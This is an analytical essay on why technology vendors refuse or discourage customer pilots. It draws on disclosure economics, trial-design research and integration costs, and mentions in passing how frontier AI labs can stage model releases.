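# Why technology vendors resist small-scale trials, and what that implies for frontier AI rollouts

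## What counts as a small-scale trial and who can refuse one

A small-scale trial is any use of a product by a limited group before wider use. A school district may give a reading program to two classrooms for a term before buying licences for every pupil, and a software company may send an update to one percent of its customers' machines and wait a day before sending it to the rest. Such trials let people find problems while few users are affected, but they take time and money, and somebody has to agree to them. Some technology vendors refuse to let customers try a product on a small scale, or set terms so expensive that few accept, and some makers release a new product to everyone at once. Their reasons also matter for artificial intelligence, where a few companies decide how fast to bring very capable models into general use.

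### From demonstration to staged rollout

Buyers and sellers use terms like "pilot" loosely. For *Fostering Market Efficiency in K-12 Ed-tech Procurement*, Morrison, Ross and colleagues (2014) interviewed American school officials about how they buy classroom technology. In those interviews, "pilot" could mean a demo, a try-out or a field test, in one classroom or several schools, for 30 days or six months.

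In a *demonstration*, the seller runs the product, usually on data it has prepared, while the customer watches. In *Why Life Science Tech Pilots Fail After The Demo*, Lazewski (2026), who builds such software for a living, calls the demo "the least reliable part of the purchase".

A *proof of concept* is a short technical test of whether a product can work in the customer's own systems, usually without real users. In Microsoft's *Is there a pilot on board?*, Chris Vandersluis, the founder of the timesheet-software company HMS Software, traces the idea to electrical engineers, who could test a circuit on a bench and damage only the board. When a prospective client asks him for a proof of concept, he asks which concepts the client wants to prove, and usually gets no answer. He suspects that most of these people lack their managers' support and hope to win it by showing them a working copy of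 the software. Some do have a real technical question, such as whether the software can handle an unusually large load of projects.

A *pilot* is a limited, real use of a product by one customer before it commits to a full purchase. Digital Promise (2014), the education nonprofit that commissioned the schools study, compared pilots with the test drive that 84 percent of Americans insist on before buying a car, and complained that many school pilots were closer to kicking the tyres. Vandersluis requires that people in a pilot fill in their actual timesheets with the new system. His own example is a borderline case. A public-sector client put about 10 percent of its intended users on the software for six months, but it had already chosen the product, and those users were to stay on it afterwards. He describes this as more like the first phase of deployment.

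In a *staged release*, the maker of a new product gives it to a few users first and widens access in steps. The first step, open only to selected customers, is a limited preview; general availability begins when any eligible customer can buy or use the product. In a *staged rollout*, the operator of a service people already use sends an update to a small share of machines or users before the rest. When one person's phone gets a new version of an app days after a friend's, the reason is probably a staged rollout.

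### Who decides, who pays and who learns

A pilot usually needs the seller's consent. The customer has to provide staff time, train people and connect the product to its other systems, and sometimes pays a fee. The *Vendor & Educator Survey on Ed-Tech Pilots*, by Digital Promise and the software trade association SIIA, defines pilots as running for a limited time and says they may be free, discounted or full price. The seller has costs too. In Cavanagh's *Districts Struggle to Judge Ed-Tech Pilot Projects* (2015), Karen Billings of SIIA said that assigning staff to help teachers through technical glitches "drives up costs for vendors", although she thought the reward was high.

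The customer gets most of the information from a pilot, by finding out whether the product suits its own organisation, but the seller gets some too. *Proof Is The Product*, from the research firm Forrester, argues that trials reveal hidden objections early and show product teams where their software succeeds or fails in real workplaces.

The maker can decide to stage a release without any customer asking for it. Staging delays some of the maker's sales, and its engineers may have to maintain two versions at once. Early users risk encountering faults first. The maker learns from the combined experience of every customer in the first group, so later users get a better product without having taken that risk.

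A seller refusing a customer's pilot and a maker declining to release in stages are separate decisions, and one doesn't reliably predict the other. A maker may stage its releases carefully and still refuse every customer who asks for a pilot, while a vendor that readily runs pilots may push each update to all its customers at once. A customer refused a pilot can buy elsewhere, but an update to a service it already depends on may arrive before it can object.

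In AI, the makers are the frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose models. How far a lab can stage a release depends on how it provides the model. With hosted access, the model runs on computers that the lab controls or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet. The lab can admit a few customers first, as labs have done in limited previews, and it can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. With open weights, anyone can download the model's numerical parameters and run a copy on their own machines. A lab can test such a model with small groups before it publishes the weights, but nobody can recall the copies afterward.

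### What a trial of a given size can detect

Suppose a product has a fault that strikes with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that one use has no bearing on the next. A single use passes without trouble with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* uses in a row pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the fault appears at least once is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 30,000 uses has about a 95 percent chance of exposing it, because the probability that all 30,000 go well is 0.9999 raised to the power 30,000, or about 0.05. A trial of 1,000 uses has less than a 10 percent chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance requires about 3/*p* uses, where *p* is the probability of the fault in any one use. Common problems therefore take far fewer uses to find. A defect that spoils one use in twenty has about a 95 percent chance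 of appearing within 60 uses, so a customer can learn from even a modest pilot that a product does not suit its staff.

A small trial is less likely to catch a rare fault. If ten employees each use a tool 20 times a day for 30 working days, their 6,000 uses have about a 45 percent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses. A maker that gives the tool to 1,000 such people passes 30,000 uses on the second day. If it instead releases the tool to a million people at once, the fault will occur about 2,000 times a day from the start.

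The formula overstates the chance that many real trials will find a fault, because it treats every use as independent. Suppose one computer in 10,000 has a configuration on which the product always crashes. Then *n* is the number of computers rather than uses, and a pilot on ten computers has a 0.1 percent chance of finding the problem, however long it lasts. Vandersluis observes in the Microsoft article that a pilot faces the same challenges as a full deployment except for the volume or complexity of the data. A fault that appears only under heavy load therefore has a *p* of zero in a small pilot.

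Someone also has to notice the results of a trial. None of the districts in the study by Morrison and colleagues described a formal pilot with standard measurements and structured data collection. One technology director said that teachers forget a pilot was a pilot and "there's no real analysis done".

### Trialability

Everett Rogers, an American scholar of how new practices spread, gave the idea that trials speed adoption its standard form. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003) lists "trialability", the degree to which people can experiment with an innovation on a limited basis, among five qualities that help explain why people adopt some innovations faster than others. His main example is hybrid seed corn in Iowa. In a 1943 study by Ryan and Gross, every farmer who adopted the seed had first planted it on part of his land, and the typical farmer took many years to plant all his land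 with it. Rogers concluded that adoption would have been much slower if farmers had been unable to sample the seed.

The Iowa study can't show that this is true, though it may well be. Every farmer ran a trial, so there was no comparison group without one. In the book's third edition, Rogers (1983) proposed that trialability is linked to faster adoption "in spite of the lack of strong evidence", citing three studies in support. He also reported that trials matter more to early adopters than to late ones, who can watch their neighbours instead.

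Even a very clear result from a small-scale trial does not guarantee quick adoption, as a case in Rogers's books shows. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three had died of scurvy by the halfway point of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795.

The other case concerns the use of fertiliser, hybrid seed and thicker planting among 107 Mississippi corn farmers. Farmers who planted more thickly without the other two practices got less corn than if they had changed nothing. Trying all three on one field would have given a farmer accurate information about the package, whereas trying only one of them, even on every field, would have been misleading. Software vendors who dislike cut-down trials can make a similar complaint.

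### Who wants pilots and who turns them down

Many vendors like trials, as one would expect if trials speed adoption. Pilots are one of the most common ways for education companies to get a foothold in a school district, according to *Ed-Tech-Product Pilots by Schools Receive New Attention* (Cavanagh, 2015). "Software vendors love pilots," a vendor executive wrote in Informa Connect's *The Top 6 Ways to Guarantee a Successful Enterprise Software Pilot* (2013), explaining that vendors believe customers rarely remove software once it is installed.

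New firms often cannot refuse a trial. SaaStr's *Why Do Enterprise Customers Insist on Pilots?* warns founders that many large customers will not buy from a start-up without one. This fits Rogers's point about early adopters, since a new firm has few existing customers for a buyer to watch. According to the investment firm Stage 2 Capital, one chief procurement officer considers it a major red flag when a company offers no pilot. AI seems to have strengthened the demand for trials. The consulting firm BCG finds that vendors are putting more effort into proofs of concept for AI products, some using the customer's real data, while buyers typically invite only one or two vendors to that stage.

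Most of these writers sell software, or advise and invest in companies that do, and the vendors they know best are those who want help with pilots. Complaints about pilots also come from this group. SaaStr concedes that sales teams probably hate pilots because they have to sell the deal twice. Sapphire Ventures' *Over 50% of Proof of Concepts Fail* (2020) surveyed IT executives at very large companies, and 78 percent said that fewer than half of their proofs of concept reached production. Even a successful pilot may not lead to a sale. Cavanagh describes six school districts whose pilots finished around the end of the school year, generally too late to budget for a purchase for the next one.

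Outright refusal is harder to find than bargaining. According to SaaS Club's *The "Yes, If" Move That Turns Enterprise Pilots Into Company-Wide Deals*, when one of the Big Four accounting firms asked the software company Templafy for a ten-person trial, Templafy's co-founder answered "yes, if" the two sides could agree on what the trial would prove and what would follow if it did. The trial led to a company-wide rollout. Apella, which sells AI for operating rooms, comes closer to a general case against pilots. In *The Pilot Dilemma in Healthcare AI*, it objects that they typically take months, demand a lot of a hospital's staff and yield results that are hard to generalise. The objection has some merit, but Apella has an obvious interest in closing sales faster.

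Some of the plainest refusals come from buyers. John Couris, the head of Tampa General Hospital, told a conference that his hospital will not do pilots. He explained to Southwick (2026), in *Why hospitals must avoid 'pilot purgatory'*, that they "are just a way to say no to people without saying it". Peter Slavin, who runs Cedars-Sinai, defended pilots on the same stage as a way to check that a product works before deploying it widely, but admitted that his hospital probably sometimes uses them to turn vendors away politely.

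Couris's rule excludes trials that drag on without a decision, but it allows limited use at the start. His head of innovation, Rachel Feinman, says in Damo Consulting's *Escaping Pilot Purgatory* that Tampa General does not switch everything on across the system overnight. The hospital starts quickly and drops whatever it cannot scale. Other buyers lack the staff to run trials. Yen (2026), in *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI*, reports that a third of surveyed technology executives named a lack of capacity to research and test tools as their main obstacle.

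Nobody appears to have counted how often vendors refuse pilots. The closest thing to a count is the 2014 schools survey by Morrison and colleagues, which mostly suggests that vendors are willing to run them. In that survey, 62 percent of district staff reported relying substantially on pilots. Of the 47 vendors, 40.5 percent were satisfied with their opportunities to run pilots and 34.1 percent were dissatisfied, so about a third apparently wanted more or better opportunities than the schools gave them. The respondents were volunteers from one sector, surveyed more than a decade ago.

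It would be hard to measure how often vendors refuse trials, because a vendor can avoid one without saying no. It can respond to a request with a polished demonstration, or quote a price for 50 users that only makes sense for 5,000. The evidence for resistance is therefore indirect, and comes mostly from what trials cost sellers and the terms sellers put in their contracts.

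## What a seller gains and loses when buyers test first

A pilot costs the seller money and delays the sale, but it may make the sale more likely. Whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely the customer was to buy without one. One vendor can therefore have good reason to agree to a pilot while another has good reason to refuse, even if their products are equally good.

### The seller's decision rule

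Let *V* be the margin the seller earns on a full sale and *C* the cost of the pilot. The chance of a full sale is *q*₀ if the seller refuses the pilot and *q*₁ if it agrees. A later sale is worth a little less than an early one, so *d* is a discount slightly below 1. Refusing is worth *q*₀·*V* on average and agreeing is worth *d*·*q*₁·*V* − *C*. The seller should offer a pilot only if

(*d*·*q*₁ − *q*₀)·*V* > *C*

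Suppose the margin is $400,000, the pilot costs $60,000, and 40 percent of pilots lead to a full sale. For a three-month delay at a firm that discounts future income by 13 percent a year, *d* is about 0.97. Before subtracting the pilot's cost, an incumbent that wins 30 percent of such customers without a pilot would gain (0.97 × 0.40 − 0.30) × $400,000, or $35,200. The pilot costs more than that, so the incumbent refuses. An unknown firm that wins only 5 percent without a pilot would gain $135,200, so it accepts. With these figures, a seller refuses if *q*₀ is above 23.8 percent and accepts if it is below.

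In this example, delay reduces the pilot's value by only $4,800. The incumbent refuses mainly because many of the customers it would pay to persuade would have bought anyway. SaaStr warns that large customers will not buy from a start-up without a pilot, which would put *q*₀ close to zero for a new firm.

A customer can change the incumbent's answer by paying a pilot fee of $25,000, which would cover the incumbent's $24,800 shortfall. The customer could also raise *q*₁ to a little over 46 percent by agreeing in advance on what it will buy if the pilot goes well, as Templafy's co-founder asked the accounting firm to do.

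The size of the deal matters too. With the same probabilities and the same $60,000 pilot, the incumbent would need a margin of about $682,000 to agree to the pilot, and the unknown firm about $178,000. Even a start-up that is eager for business may refuse a small customer, because connecting the product to the customer's systems costs almost as much as it would for a large one.

The formula covers one sale. If the vendor expects to learn something useful for its product, or wants a well-known customer to show to others, it should add the value of that to the gain. If it expects every other customer to demand the same treatment, it should add that to the cost.

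A vendor may also believe that *q*₁ is lower than *q*₀ because it expects the product to disappoint. It would then refuse a pilot even if the pilot cost it nothing. Since the confident incumbent also refuses, the customer has to judge what the refusal means.

### Refusal as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that the customer should assume the worst, an argument economists call unravelling. Suppose five vendors sell products worth $100,000, $80,000, $60,000, $40,000 and $20,000 to a customer. Each vendor knows what its own product is worth. The customer knows the five figures but can't match them to vendors without a test.

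If every vendor refuses a test, the customer will pay the average value of the products, $60,000, for any of them. The two best vendors can get more by allowing a test, so they do. The average for the other three is then $40,000, so the vendor with the $60,000 product allows a test too. That leaves an average of $30,000, so the vendor with the $40,000 product does the same. Only the worst vendor still refuses, and the customer correctly values its product at $20,000.

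The argument holds only if tests cost nothing and buyers know that the seller is informed, according to the literature summary in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026). Buyers must also draw the right conclusion from the seller's silence. All of these conditions are hard to meet in enterprise software.

Suppose each vendor has to spend $25,000 on the test. The best vendor still offers one, because it would keep $75,000, which is more than the $60,000 average it would get without a test. The average of the rest is then $50,000, so the vendor with the $80,000 product offers a test too, for a net $55,000. That lowers the average to $40,000. The vendor with the $60,000 product would net only $35,000 with a test, so it refuses even though its product is decent. The process stops there, with three vendors offering no test.

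A disclosure cost does not always keep sellers silent. If the test costs only $5,000, the five vendors still unravel completely, because the gaps between their products are much larger than the cost. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, prove a more general version and call the usual claim that disclosure costs imply silence "common, but incorrect". When very bad products are common enough, buyers expect so little of a silent seller that it is better off paying to disclose. But if the gaps between neighbouring sellers keep shrinking toward the bottom of the range, any positive cost leaves some of them silent.

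A vendor may also not know how well its product will suit a particular customer. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this lets informed sellers withhold bad news, since buyers can't distinguish them from sellers with no news. Enterprise software vendors often don't know, because performance depends on data and habits they have never seen. Some sellers may even prefer not to find out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, cite a theory that firms avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it.

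Bertomeu and colleagues treat the two problems as one by assuming that each seller has its own disclosure cost, which buyers cannot see. An uninformed seller is then one whose cost is infinite. This fits pilots fairly well, because a customer seldom knows what a pilot would cost the vendor. Suppose half of all vendors have a suitable product, 40 percent of these refuse pilots because of the expense, and 80 percent of the other vendors refuse. A refusal then raises the chance that the product is unsuitable from 50 percent to 67 percent, which is evidence but not proof.

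Bertomeu and colleagues also estimated their model on earnings forecasts that company managers chose to publish. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which managers facing one fixed, known cost would have withheld. The estimated costs were high on average and varied considerably between cases. This supports the idea of hidden costs, although earnings forecasts are very different from software pilots.

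The weakest assumption may be that buyers draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. Jin, Luca and Martin had 422 people play a disclosure game for 45 rounds, switching between the roles of sender and receiver. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or say nothing, and the receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high guesses. In theory, only a sender with a 1 should stay silent, so senders would stay silent in about 20 percent of rounds.

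Senders stayed silent 35.2 percent of the time. They reported about 95 percent of 4s and 5s but only 43 percent of 2s. Hiding low numbers often benefited them because receivers were too trusting. When receivers never learned the hidden numbers, their guesses after a silence were 27.8 percent too high on average, and the error persisted through all 45 rounds. When they learned the true number after every round, they slowly became more sceptical. In the last five rounds, their average guess was 1.43, against a true average of 1.33. In the version Jin and colleagues published in 2021, senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders withheld information accordingly.

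Jin and colleagues concluded that unravelling is unlikely for things people buy rarely, like houses and cars. A company that replaces its payroll software once a decade is in the same position, and it never finds out how the products it turned down would have performed. Professional buyers may be warier than students in a laboratory. The chief procurement officer who sees the lack of a pilot as a red flag draws the inference that Grossman and Milgrom recommended, but one officer is not much evidence about other buyers.

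Some film distributors keep a film from critics until it opens, much as a vendor refuses a trial. Jin and colleagues describe research by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo in which these films tended to be worse and audiences did not fully account for that.

Good sellers sometimes have reasons to keep quiet. In one theory that Jin and colleagues review, sellers of middling quality are eager to prove themselves, so the best sellers stand out by not trying to. An incumbent with a strong reputation might refuse pilots for this reason. In another theory, a seller with good news stays silent because disclosing it would make later silence harder to explain. For example, a vendor that grants a pilot for this year's product may face awkward questions if it refuses one for next year's.

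A vendor may offer a demonstration instead of a pilot. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a furnace salesman who shows a chart of projected lifetime costs that favours one model. The chart may be accurate, but the customer should still wonder why the salesman chose it. A buyer should likewise wonder why a vendor chose the data it prepared for a demonstration.

### When a trial splits the market

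The unravelling argument also assumes that every buyer would rank the products in the same order, but a pilot of the same product may go well at one hospital and badly at the next. Johnson and Myatt (2006), in *On the Simple Economics of Advertising, Marketing, and Product Design*, distinguish hype, which makes all buyers want a product more, from real information, which spreads their valuations apart. They find that in many settings the seller's profit falls at first as buyers' valuations diverge, then rises again when they are far apart.

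A small example reproduces the U. Suppose a product costs $40 to supply, and buyers who have not tested it all value it at $100. The seller charges $100 and earns $60 on each sale. Now suppose a trial shows half the buyers that the product is worth more than $100 to them, and the other half that it is worth less. The seller charges everyone the same price, so it can either set a low price and sell to everyone or set a high price and sell only to those who value the product more.

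| What buyers think the product is worth | Most profitable price | Profit per potential buyer |
|---|---|---|
| $100 for everyone (no trial) | $100 | $60 |
| $120 or $80 | $80 or $120 | $40 |
| $150 or $50 | $150 | $55 |
| $160 or $40 | $160 | $60 |
| $200 or $0 | $200 | $80 |

If a trial leaves half the buyers valuing the product at $150 and half at $50, the seller earns $110 on each buyer in the first half, or $55 per potential buyer, and would rather they bought without a trial. The worst trial for the seller in the table is one that separates buyers only slightly, because the seller must then cut its price or lose half its sales. If the trial instead convinces 40 percent of buyers that the product is worth $250 and the other 60 percent that it is worth nothing, the average value is still $100. The seller now charges $250 and earns $210 on each of the 40 percent who buy, or $84 per potential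 buyer, so it prefers to offer the trial.

The extra $24 in the last case comes entirely from not supplying the 60 percent of customers who have no use for the product. Without the trial, the seller would have spent $40 on each of them. If supply costs nothing, the seller earns $100 per potential buyer with or without the trial. Much software costs very little to supply to one more user. On this reasoning, a vendor whose buyers will buy without a trial has little to gain from offering one, unless customers the product doesn't suit are expensive to support or likely to leave.

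The loss in the middle of the table depends on the seller charging every customer the same price. An enterprise vendor that negotiates each contract could charge $150 to one customer and $50 to another, and would earn an average of $60, the same as with no trial. But it would need to know how each trial went, and a customer with an excellent result has good reason to hide its enthusiasm until it has signed.

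### What changes when sellers know more or buyers can go elsewhere

Many software companies offer free trials, which is puzzling if untested buyers will pay the average value and supply is nearly free. Gan and Wu (2025), in *From Doubt to Devotion*, explain this by what the seller knows. In their model, a single seller knows whether its service suits the buyer, perhaps from data on similar customers, but cannot credibly tell the buyer. Only a suitable service produces benefits, which arrive at random moments. The buyer learns what a benefit is worth when the first one arrives. Supply costs nothing, and the seller can commit to a price schedule in advance.

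If the seller knew no more than the buyer, it would do best to sell the whole contract at the start, but a seller that knows its service is suitable may do better by giving some of it away. As a numerical example of Gan and Wu's condition, suppose a suitable service produces an average of one benefit a month over a two-year contract. Each benefit is worth the same amount to a given buyer, and that amount is equally likely to be anywhere from $5,000 to $15,000.

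A sceptical buyer who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the service is suitable would pay at most $72,000 at the start. The seller could instead offer a free trial of about three months and then charge $7,500 a month for the remaining time. The buyer has a 95 percent chance of seeing a benefit during the trial, and there is a 75 percent chance that the benefit is worth at least the price, so the seller can expect to earn about $112,000 this way. If the buyer starts with 60 percent confidence, the seller can charge $144,000 at the start, which is more than the trial would earn. In this example, a good seller offers a trial only when the buyer's initial confidence is below 47 percent. The decision rule gave the same result for the unknown firm and the incumbent.

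Unlike the worst vendor in the unravelling argument, an unsuitable seller here copies the trial offer because the trial costs it nothing, so the buyer learns about the service only by using it. A $60,000 enterprise pilot would discourage such imitation, which suggests that a customer can learn more from a vendor's willingness to pay for a pilot than from its offer of a free trial. Gan and Wu also find that the pressure on good sellers to prove themselves can distort trials so badly that good and bad sellers alike would be better off if they had never had the private information.

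In *Uncharted Waters*, Zhang (2026) studies a new product whose buyer can search for an alternative at a cost. Neither side knows in advance whether the product fits the buyer. The seller knows only the average attractiveness of the alternatives and the range they fall in, so it chooses the price and trial that maximize its worst-case profit.

When alternatives are easy to examine, the seller charges a high price and gives the buyer only vague information about fit. A buyer with a lukewarm impression may look at the alternatives, find nothing better and come back. When alternatives are hard enough to examine, the seller prefers a trial that shows clearly whether the product fits, because a buyer who learns that it does will buy it without looking further.

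Zhang applies this to different kinds of product by supposing that buyers can easily compare small improvements on familiar goods with what already exists. Sellers of smart thermostats should then favour short trials, or trials with some features missing. Portable wireless speakers are harder to compare because they trade sound quality for convenience, so their sellers should favour long trials and thorough demonstrations. A seller may therefore resist testing by agreeing to a trial that is too weak for the buyer to learn what they need to know. This result depends on the seller not knowing exactly how attractive the alternatives are likely to be. If it did, providing full information would always be its best choice.

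*Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) models sellers who compete directly. A buyer wants to estimate an unknown quantity and can purchase measurements from several sellers, some with precise data and others with noisy data. Each seller decides how many free measurements to provide, up to a limit, and the buyer judges the quality of the seller's data from how much those measurements vary. The buyer then holds an auction and buys from the seller offering the best combination of apparent quality and cost.

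Free samples carry two risks for a seller. If they show that its data are noisy, it will probably lose the auction. If they show that its data are precise, it may win but sell less, because the buyer needs fewer precise measurements. A buyer who comes to believe that the typical error is half as large buys half as many measurements from a seller with the same cost. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for any number of sellers, all of them may withhold samples if the gap between good and bad data is wide enough. Their proof uses a case in which buyers start out believing that most sellers are good, so a sample can lower their opinion of a seller more than it can raise it.

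Competition can overcome this. For any fixed gap in quality, once there are enough sellers, the only stable outcome is for all of them to give away the maximum number of samples. With many rivals, at least one is likely to look good and charge a low price, so a seller that holds back samples will almost never win. In simulations, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also found markets that could settle at intermediate numbers of samples, sometimes with several stable outcomes under the same conditions.

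Several of their assumptions matter for software. Sellers commit to a number of samples before they know how good their data will be for a particular buyer, they can't choose flattering samples, and the buyer can't use the free data for its actual work. The commitment assumption is realistic for a vendor with a fixed policy on pilots. It is less realistic for a vendor that decides case by case after meeting the customer, because it may already suspect how the pilot will go.

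### Which predictions anyone has checked

A vendor could test the decision rule by granting pilots to a random half of the customers who ask and comparing how many in each half eventually buy. That would measure *q*₁ and *q*₀, and the vendor already knows its margins and costs. No vendor appears to have published such an experiment for enterprise pilots.

The closest evidence is a large experiment on the length of free trials. Yoganarasimhan, Barzegary and Pani (2020), in *Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials*, analysed data from a software firm with a near-monopoly in its category. The firm randomly gave 337,724 new users a trial of 7, 14 or 30 days. Giving everyone 7 days raised subscriptions by 5.59 percent over the firm's previous standard of 30 days, while 14 days made no significant difference.

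Supporting one more trial user cost the firm almost nothing, so the result is about *q*₁ rather than *C*. One likely reason is that some people need the software for only a few days, to edit a document or set up a website, and a long trial lets them finish without paying. Beginners and students were more likely to respond best to the shortest trial, and experienced users to the 30-day one. Choosing the trial length for each user raised the gain to 6.81 percent.

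Every user in Yoganarasimhan and colleagues' experiment got a trial, so we can't tell what would have happened without one. Free use also explains little about company-wide systems, because no customer can finish with one in a month. The experiment does show that a dominant seller can profit from giving buyers less time to test. We don't know whether a firm with many rivals would have found the same, and testing the prediction about competition requires that comparison.

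A researcher could test unravelling on software by comparing customer renewal rates at vendors that refuse pilots and vendors that allow them. If refusal is a sign of a worse product, vendors that refuse should lose more customers than vendors of similar size and costs that allow pilots. Hardly anyone records refusals, which makes this comparison difficult. The laboratory game tested how people interpret silence, and the film research examined silence in a real market, but neither involved a business deciding on a large purchase.

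Johnson and Myatt's U-shaped profit curve also implies that vendors whose products are indispensable to a few customers and useless to the rest will offer pilots readily, while vendors whose products suit nearly everyone moderately well will avoid them. To check this, a researcher would need to measure how much customers' valuations differ after a pilot, which vendors may know but have no reason to publish. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction with pilots.

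Support for the newest models is still mostly theoretical. Gan and Wu point out that Salesforce and HubSpot offer free trials of their business software, as their model predicts. A real test would have to compare products that buyers doubt with products they already trust. Zhang cites laboratory experiments on an earlier model of how sellers discourage buyers from shopping around, but that model concerned pricing tactics such as discounts for buying immediately. His own prediction would be fairly easy to check, because free trial lengths are usually public.

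## Integration costs and lock-in

The $60,000 pilot cost in the last section's example was an assumption. For software that a whole organisation depends on, much of a pilot's cost comes from *integration*, the work of connecting the product to the customer's existing systems and data. Customers who have paid for this work are slow to leave, which gives vendors a reason to want pilots.

### What comes before the first login

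If a state transportation department wants 50 of its 5,000 employees to try a new system for managing road repairs, engineers have to connect the system to the department's existing logins before any of them can use it for real work. The engineers also have to set permissions, so that a crew leader can close a job but only a manager can approve the spending.

Next, someone has to export the old records of roads, equipment and unfinished jobs, correct them, convert them to the new format and check the result. A pilot in one district can leave out most of the records, but working out how to convert them takes nearly as long as it does for a full rollout. For example, if the old system marks a closed road in three different ways, the engineers have to find all three even for a pilot.

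The repair system also needs interfaces to exchange data with other software. It has to send crews' hours to payroll and deduct the parts they use from the stock list. An interface takes about as long to build for one timesheet as for a million. The department's security staff then have to check where the data goes and who could access it, because even in a small pilot, a flaw in one interface can expose the whole payroll system. Training comes last, and its cost does grow with the number of people trained.

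With invented but plausible figures, the bill might look like this:

| Work | Pilot for 50 people | System for 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and permissions | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Data migration | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Interfaces | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Security review | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Training and support, at $100 a person | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | $175,000 | $670,000 |
| Cost per user | $3,500 | $134 |

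The pilot serves 1 percent of the employees for 26 percent of the cost. In practice, the costs in the first four rows would grow somewhat for the full system, since other districts have their own exceptions, but by far less than a hundredfold.

If the department buys after the pilot, the setup work isn't wasted, because the same interfaces can serve everyone. But if only 40 percent of pilots lead to a full sale, the average pilot wastes 60 percent of $175,000, or $105,000, and the vendor and the customer have to agree on who bears that loss. They can avoid most of that loss by creating 50 accounts by hand and loading a file of sample data. Employees could then decide whether they like the screens, but the pilot wouldn't test whether the system works with payroll.

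### How vendors price the work

The National Academies' *Practices for Transportation Agency Procurement and Management of Advanced Technologies* (2025), a guide for American state transportation departments, offers some of the best evidence on how vendors see these costs. Its researchers interviewed 15 technology vendors, most represented by two to five people. The only stated selection criterion was familiarity with working for such departments.

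One implementation specialist said that "system integrations are the biggest—and riskiest—items for vendors to bid on." An integration can cost a few thousand dollars, or tens or hundreds of thousands if the vendor has to write software that sits between the two systems. To estimate the cost, the vendor needs to find out where the other system runs, whether it has a programming interface that the customer has a licence to use, and how often the two systems must exchange data.

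Customers often don't fully describe their existing systems when they ask for bids. National Academies researchers collected 75 requests for proposals, the documents in which transportation departments invite bids. These listed 60 detailed requirements on average, but only 24 thoroughly described the department's existing systems. Vendors who have to guess either bid low and take the risk or raise the price to cover the worst case.

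The vendors said contracts normally run three to five years. A vendor that underestimates an integration by $100,000 can spread the loss over a five-year contract at $20,000 a year. A three-month pilot doesn't provide those years of fees unless it leads to a sale, so a vendor has more reason to pad the price of a pilot or decline it. Some vendors preferred to help define the integrations before pricing them, which would also work for a pilot if the customer paid for the definition work.

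After a customer signs a contract, its employees check the configured product against the requirements, a step called user acceptance testing. Vendors told the National Academies researchers that this should take at most three to four weeks for most products, because users lose their willingness to test. The limit applies to a product the customer has already bought, so it is weak evidence about whether vendors resist pilots. The same vendors wanted to give users early versions throughout the deployment.

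The interviewers asked about prices, decisions to bid, faults in requests for proposals, demonstrations and deployment, but did not ask directly whether vendors refuse pilots. The interviews support the claim that integration is costly and hard to predict, but do not show how often it leads vendors to refuse a pilot. Vendors who avoid public customers altogether might have given different answers.

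### Products that need everyone

Some products are hard to judge in a pilot even if integration is free. A messaging system is useful because people can reach each other on it. In a company of 5,000, a pilot with 50 employees includes 1 percent of the staff but only about 0.01 percent of the pairs who could message each other (1,225 of about 12.5 million).

Shared records have a similar problem. Suppose one hospital ward in ten has a new record system and patients move between wards at random. Only one in a thousand patients who pass through three wards will have a complete record in the new system. For the rest, staff must enter information twice or engineers must build temporary links to the old system. Business planning systems, which keep a company's orders, stock and accounts in one set of records, have the same problem. Their vendors can reasonably argue that a small pilot makes the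 product look worse than it is.

This argument is weaker when the pilot covers a self-contained unit. A clinic whose patients seldom go elsewhere can test a record system properly, but the same number of staff spread across ten hospitals can't.

Switching everyone at once has its own risks. In 2005 Yong Han and colleagues reported on a children's hospital in Pittsburgh that introduced electronic ordering on all its wards in six days. Among children transferred from other hospitals, deaths rose from 2.8 percent to 6.6 percent. Staff used to prepare orders before a child arrived, but the new system did not let them. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the system caused the increase in deaths, but a trial on one ward might well have revealed the problem with orders.

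Other hospitals have fared better. In 2016 Michael Barnett, Ateev Mehrotra and Anupam Jena compared 17 American hospitals that had switched to new electronic records with 399 others nearby, and found no significant rise in deaths, readmissions or safety problems. Neither study compared phased with all-at-once introduction, so we can't tell from them which is safer. The National Academies guide cites research by McKinsey and Oxford on 5,400 technology projects, in which larger projects tended to perform worse. That mildly favors smaller steps, but a large project can also proceed in phases.

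### When lock-in makes vendors eager

Once the transportation department has paid $670,000 for its repair system, it would have to pay roughly that much again to move to an equally good rival. Economists call this a switching cost. At renewal, the vendor could charge up to $134,000 a year more than the rival for five years before the department would save money by leaving.

Rival vendors know this too, so they compete hard for customers who are not yet locked in. Paul Klemperer developed much of the theory in the 1980s, and he and Joseph Farrell later called the typical pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs". A vendor that expects to earn an extra $670,000 from a customer later can afford to give up as much as that to win the customer. A cheap pilot is one such bargain. The vendor executive described the same incentive when writing that software companies love pilots because customers rarely remove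 what they have installed.

Farrell and Klemperer's work also suggests why established vendors may offer new customers less generous terms than new vendors do. If a vendor has to offer everyone the same terms, a bargain for new customers also reduces what it earns from the customers it has already locked in. A new vendor has no locked-in customers, so it doesn't lose this revenue. An established vendor can avoid the loss by negotiating each contract separately.

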